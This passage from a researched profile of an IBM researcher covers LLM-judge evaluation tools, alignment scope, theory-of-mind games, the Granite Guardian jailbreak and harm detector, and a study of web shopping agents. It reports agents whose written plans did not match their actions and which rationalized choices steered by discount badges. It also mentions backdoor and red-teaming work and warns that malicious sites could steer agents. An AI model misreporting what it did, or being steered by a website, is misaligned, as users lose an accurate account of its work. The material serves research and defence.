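The team first interviewed five practitioners at IBM, several of whom distrusted synthetic test data. They worried that models would in effect be tested on their own output, and that biases would grow with each round of generation. One called synthetic data a "copy of a copy". They also doubted that LLMs could write the ambiguous cases that best test a criterion.

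The feature lets users choose a subject area, a persona such as an angry customer, a length, and the number of examples for each permitted answer. Users can also request borderline cases, for which the LLM first describes what would fall between the permitted answers and then writes an example that fits that description. They can highlight part of an example and have the LLM rephrase, lengthen, shorten, or replace it.

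*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical scenario to show why borderline cases help. An engineer defines biased text as text that considers only one perspective. The tool generates an opinion column that mentions several perspectives but clearly favors one, and the judge labels it unbiased. From the judge's explanation, the engineer sees that it applied her definition literally, so she changes the definition to "favoring one side, group, or outcome".

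However, the generated examples don't always match their intended labels. In a sample from the EMNLP paper, an LLM was prompted to write a toxic reply from a customer service agent, but it gave polite directions for updating billing details and warned that the system can be "a little finicky". If the user accepted the intended label without reading the text, the judge's correct answer would be counted as an error.

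The EMNLP paper tested the feature on only five people, two of whom tried EvalAssist both with and without it. Do and colleagues ran a larger study with 24 practitioners. Each wrote two criteria, one for bias in news sentences and one for politeness, and had generated examples to help with only one of them. Without the feature, they could write their own test cases or use ten real examples from the researchers, and 13 used the real ones. Offering the real examples made the comparison fairer, since people in pilot sessions had found it difficult to invent test cases on the spot.

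Twenty of the 24 participants (83%) preferred working with the generator, mainly for its speed and variety. Two preferred working without it, and two had no preference. With the generator, participants produced more and longer test cases and reported no extra workload. But the extra examples did not lead to measurably better criteria. Participants were about equally satisfied with their criteria with or without the generator, and the judge's agreement with their expectations was also similar.

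Do and colleagues concluded that synthetic examples were as effective as handmade ones. That conclusion is too strong, because a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest difference. The study also used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write the examples and to judge them, although the EMNLP paper had described using separate models as good practice. The results therefore do not show whether the practitioners' worry about circular testing is justified.

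### Whether the judges can be trusted

Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues raise the main objection in the title of a 2025 paper, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always preferred the longest summary would be reliable but not valid.

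In IBM's UIST study, position bias appeared in 35% of the runs. A run covers several outputs, so the proportion of individual verdicts affected may be lower. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current models show this bias.

Desmond and colleagues compared EvalAssist's judges with human ratings on several datasets and found that no judge was best at every task. The judges did better on simple criteria than on subtle ones, where they tended to score more harshly than people did. People also tended to disagree with each other on the subtle criteria, so inconsistent human ratings may explain some of the gap. The judges were generally better at pairwise comparison than at direct assessment, but more of IBM's users preferred direct assessment.

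The IBM team cited outside research with mixed results. One study found more than 80% agreement between LLM judges and people, while another found that LLM judges missed deliberately introduced flaws in half of cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares prompt designs, rating scales and models, and *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes best practices for using LLM judges.

Having people refine the criteria answers part of the objection. They can notice when a judge has taken a definition too literally, as in the example of the biased column, a kind of problem that would remain even with a much better model. But this does not show that the judge will apply the improved criterion correctly to thousands of new outputs. EvalAssist users typically test a criterion on a handful of examples, and they may rewrite it until it fits those examples but few others.

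Agreement with people, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also uses to assess LLM judges, is weaker evidence than it seems. In the screenshot of the four dress summaries, the user expected the judge to reject three and accept one. The judge rejected all four, so it agreed with the user on 75% of them even though it gave the same answer every time. With so few examples, a high agreement rate may mean only that most outputs were bad.

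A judge can also agree with a user whose criterion is wrong. If one user wanted the party email to mention every holiday and another wanted it to mention none, each could reach full agreement with a judge, and the two judges would then give opposite verdicts on the same email. When the criterion is faithfulness to a policy document, there is usually a correct answer, but the user and the judge can both get it wrong.

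Some participants in the UIST study also reached agreement with the judge by changing their own expected answers after reading its explanations. One said the judge had been "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". That person may have been right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict could also lead users to change correct answers, which would be a form of overreliance.

People change their standards as they grade, even without pressure from a model acting as judge. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), for which nine practitioners tried a similar tool. Someone who changes an answer may therefore have come to understand their own standard better, or may have given it up because of the model's judgment, and the agreement rate is the same in both cases.

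Do and colleagues' study had a partial safeguard against this. Each participant labeled 20 examples for bias and 20 for politeness before the session, so the researchers had the participants' own judgments from before the judge's explanations could influence them. A team using EvalAssist could do the same by labeling some outputs in advance and keeping them out of the refining process. A second person would need to label the same outputs independently to check whether the labels were sound.

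## Alignment, adversarial testing and web agents

An EvalAssist criterion covers one kind of output for one team. Alignment is the broader task of making an AI system act according to people's intentions and values, which is difficult because, as with the office party email, people want different things. From late 2024, Ashktorab co-authored three papers, all led by colleagues, on whose values a model should follow, whether models adapt to the person or program they are interacting with, and whether web agents respect what their users care about.

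### Whose values, and for how long

AI companies typically train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that these general values are not enough, because one set has to serve every user in every setting. It cites studies in which the values of language models leaned toward dominant cultures. It also objects that the usual approach follows the golden rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, and neglects the "platinum rule", to treat others as *they* would like. To follow the platinum rule, a model has to know something about the person it is dealing with.

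They proposed describing any alignment effort along three dimensions. Competence is what the model has to learn, which may be knowledge, a skill such as summarizing emails, or a behavior such as politeness. Transience is whether the lesson holds everywhere (semantic alignment), such as not stealing, or only at a certain time or in a certain context (episodic alignment), such as a company's rule that employees need a manager's approval before booking a flight. Audience ranges from one person to a small group, a community or everyone.

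By this scheme, most alignment research deals with general behaviors for everyone, and the other combinations need different techniques. Developers can build a permanent rule into a model by retraining it, but a rule for one context has to take effect while the model is in use, for instance through a small add-on that software activates when needed. When the audience is one person, that user can also adapt by forming a mental model of the system while it adjusts to them.

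The paper's main example is a hypothetical AI system for mental health counseling. An American version might emphasize empathy and personal strategies, adapt to each client, and talk to the client in private. A Chinese version might emphasize family and social harmony, follow established practice, and let relatives see some of its output. The example supports the paper's basic complaint, because "be helpful" does not settle whether relatives may read a client's conversation.

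The therapy example also exposes some problems. Varshney and colleagues class the Chinese version as semantic because the norms behind it change slowly. But they defined semantic alignment as what applies in all contexts, and one country's norms are closer to the flight-booking rule. The example gives each country a single attitude to therapy, so the Chinese version would serve a Chinese client who wanted privacy as badly as a generic model would. The researchers hoped that a well-chosen scope would contain few conflicts, but even an audience of two, a client and her mother, can disagree. The paper reports no experiment and leaves open how to choose the scope.

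### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A system that serves one person has to adjust to that person. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that the usual tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think or will do, cannot show whether a language model adjusts in this way. These tests typically ask questions about a story, such as where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. The researchers called this kind of prediction literal theory of mind, and they called adapting one's own behavior to the other party functional theory of mind. People who can predict what someone will do generally act on the prediction, so a test designed for people can measure the prediction alone. The researchers doubted that language models also act on their predictions.

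Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Their performance was measured by regret, which is the reward the best possible play would have earned minus the reward the model earned. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, perfect play has a regret of 0 per round and random play has an expected regret of 1. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, little better than random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A basic learning program that kept a table of the rewards from past moves had a regret of 0.08.

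Even when the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, exactly what the opponent would do next, its regret was 0.24, nearly three times that of the table. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had lower regret than the table, at 0.07, although it predicted only 64% of the moves correctly. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to the model's previous moves.

These results are good evidence that a prediction score cannot stand in for a test of adaptation, but weaker evidence that existing benchmarks are "broken", as the paper's full title puts it. If an opponent plays "Rock" every time, a language model will naturally continue the transcript with "Rock", which has little to do with understanding the opponent. When the researchers asked another model, Mixtral, for its prediction instead of having it continue the text, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. The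 models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results have aged more than the distinction between prediction and adaptation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats that distinction and treats it as a deeper criticism than the worry that test questions have leaked into training data.

Riemer and colleagues recommended interactive games as tests, such as a word game from Ashktorab's 2020 research. WordBot rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess, so it would probably have done badly on such a test.

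### Red-teaming and harm detection

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses, while routine evaluation measures how well a system does on a chosen set of tasks. For example, a company might evaluate a human resources chatbot by checking its answers to 200 ordinary questions about leave. A red team might make 200 attempts to trick it into revealing a colleague's salary, and one success would matter even if the other 199 attempts failed.

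Ashktorab has done two pieces of work related to red-teaming, but does not appear to have led a red-teaming study of language models or made a public statement about it. IBM lists an interview study on red-teaming among its CHI 2026 papers, but it is by Adriana Alvarado Garcia and others.

Ashktorab and her colleagues presented the Backdoor Game at IUI in 2021. They used it to study backdoor attacks with human players, and it resembles the guessing session that she and Dugan ran at the 2019 conference.

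The other is IBM's harm-detection model. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of models that check what users type into an LLM and what it answers. They check for violence, profanity, social bias and other harmful content, and for jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules. They can also check for answers that aren't supported by the documents supplied with them, which was the problem with the hallucinated drafts in Ashktorab's study of personnel policies.

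To train the detector, IBM had three people independently label each of 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses. An early version of the detector then rated more examples, and the human labelers were given the 1,000 with the least certain ratings. The team also added synthetic data, including artificial jailbreak attempts. Ashktorab is one of 23 authors but is not one of the five joint first authors or the four corresponding authors, so the paper is weak evidence that she has expertise in adversarial testing.

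Granite Guardian scored 0.871 on tests of harmful content, where the score is the probability that the model rates a random harmful text as riskier than a random harmless one. A detector can score well and still raise many false alarms if a low rating is enough to trigger a warning. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports tests of a later version of Granite Guardian by the developers of a rival detector. The later version did better than their own model on plainly harmful requests but flagged 55% of 532 harmless examples. Their model flagged 47% of the same examples, which may have been unusually difficult.

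### Web agents and discount badges

A GUI agent carries out tasks by operating websites or programs through their visible interface. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how far such agents act on what their users care about. Ashktorab and two of her co-authors, Hyo Jin Do and Werner Geyer, were at IBM. The other seven, including lead author Simret Gebreegziabher, were at the University of Notre Dame.

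The researchers built replicas of six websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Airbnb, so that the advertisements and rankings would not change between runs. They gave the agent 14 tasks to do for a user called Sarah, from buying milk to buying a condo. In the baseline runs the agent received only the task. In some other runs the instructions also gave Sarah one of 12 personas. Six were abstract values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation. The other six were concrete preferences, such as vegan food, luxury or local businesses. Six of the 14 tasks had promotional cues on the page, such as red discount labels and best-seller badges.

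The four agents were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, all from 2024 or 2025. The agent reached the final page in 427 runs, about 76% of the total. Of these, 220 were runs with a value, 152 were runs with a preference and 55 were baseline runs. The researchers recorded what the agent chose and how many steps it took. They also compared its written reasoning with its actions and labeled each run aligned, partially aligned or misaligned.

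The personas changed what the agents did. With universalism, for example, agents tended to pick organic products. Agents given abstract values mostly worked out what the value might mean on that page, while those given concrete preferences went straight to a filter or search term. The researchers compared runs by counting pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter, and scoring the similarity of any two runs from 0 to 1. Runs with the same persona averaged 0.17 and runs with different personas 0.08, a significant difference (p < 0.001). The researchers describe this as "high intra-value consistency", but 0.17 is low, perhaps partly because the comparison mixed different tasks.

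Agents took fewer steps on the tasks with promotional cues:

| Agent | Values, no cues | Values, cues | Preferences, no cues | Preferences, cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 3.50 |

The difference was significant for every agent except Operator. But the table appears to compare six tasks that had cues with eight different tasks that did not, and some tasks, such as renting a car, take more steps than others, such as buying a product, regardless of what is on the page. The researchers adjusted for the type of task and still found a significant reduction (p < 0.001), but running each task both with and without the badges would have been a better test.

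When Sarah was frugal and wanted headphones, agents consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. One agent justified choosing a pair reduced from $107.99 to $89.99 by calling it good value for money. The researchers treated such explanations as rationalizations, although their scoring rules accepted using a discount filter as a sign of frugality.

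Gebreegziabher and colleagues called the mismatch between what agents wrote and what they did a reasoning-action gap. In the coffee shop task, Sarah valued tradition and needed a café to work from. Agents wrote that they would look for a family-owned or long-established place, then searched for "coffee shop", filtered for ratings above four stars, and took the first result. A high rating doesn't indicate a café's age or who owns it, but anyone who read only the stated plan would have thought the agent had understood the request. They acknowledged that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

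Aligned runs took 1.77 more steps on average than misaligned ones (p = 0.002), and the researchers suggested that longer deliberation might be a precondition for alignment. The link is much weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an effect size of 0.13, which would mean that alignment accounted for 13% of the variation in step counts, but its other figures for the same test imply about 3%. The test also seems to have included the 55 baseline runs, which had no stated value to align with. And if an agent needs more steps to find a family-owned café, that doesn't show that extra steps would improve its choices elsewhere.

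In the baseline runs, agents tended to choose cheap and highly rated products, which the researchers interpreted as implicit values of frugality and conformity. On average, the milk they chose was at the 28th percentile of available prices, the headphones at the 9th and the shoes at the 42nd. However, the 55 runs were spread over 14 tasks, so each average is based on about four purchases.

The badges were ordinary marketing and nobody was trying to break the agents, so this was not red-teaming. But the researchers warned that a malicious website could steer an agent the same way. They suggested showing users each step of an agent's plan and letting them interrupt it. They also raised the idea of hiding discount badges from agents, though users who want a bargain might not like that.

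### Notre Dame, EvalAgent and her present post

The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which the university and the company founded together, partly funded the GUI agent study. According to its *Collaborative Projects* page, the lab launched eleven projects in mid-2024 with almost $300,000 in total. Ashktorab and her IBM colleague Michelle Brachman worked with Diego Gómez-Zará and Toby Jia-Jun Li of Notre Dame on how to evaluate generative AI using criteria that the people affected help to set.

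The project produced MetricMate, a tool that helps a user break a broad criterion into smaller statements that an LLM judge can test. In the lab's July 2025 blog post *Can We Trust AI to Judge?*, Ashktorab said that people wrongly assume evaluation is "easy to define, static, and remains consistent over time". The team had seen criteria drift in its own user studies. It planned to let several people refine criteria together and to build a similar tool for AI agents. EvalAgent, which Ashktorab and colleagues presented at IUI in 2026, also extends her evaluation work to agents. The Notre Dame project ended in December 2025, according to the lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report*, which lists Ashktorab among its IBM researchers.

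The proceedings of IUI, held in Cyprus from March 23 to 26, 2026, list her affiliation as IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York. Her position after that date is unclear.
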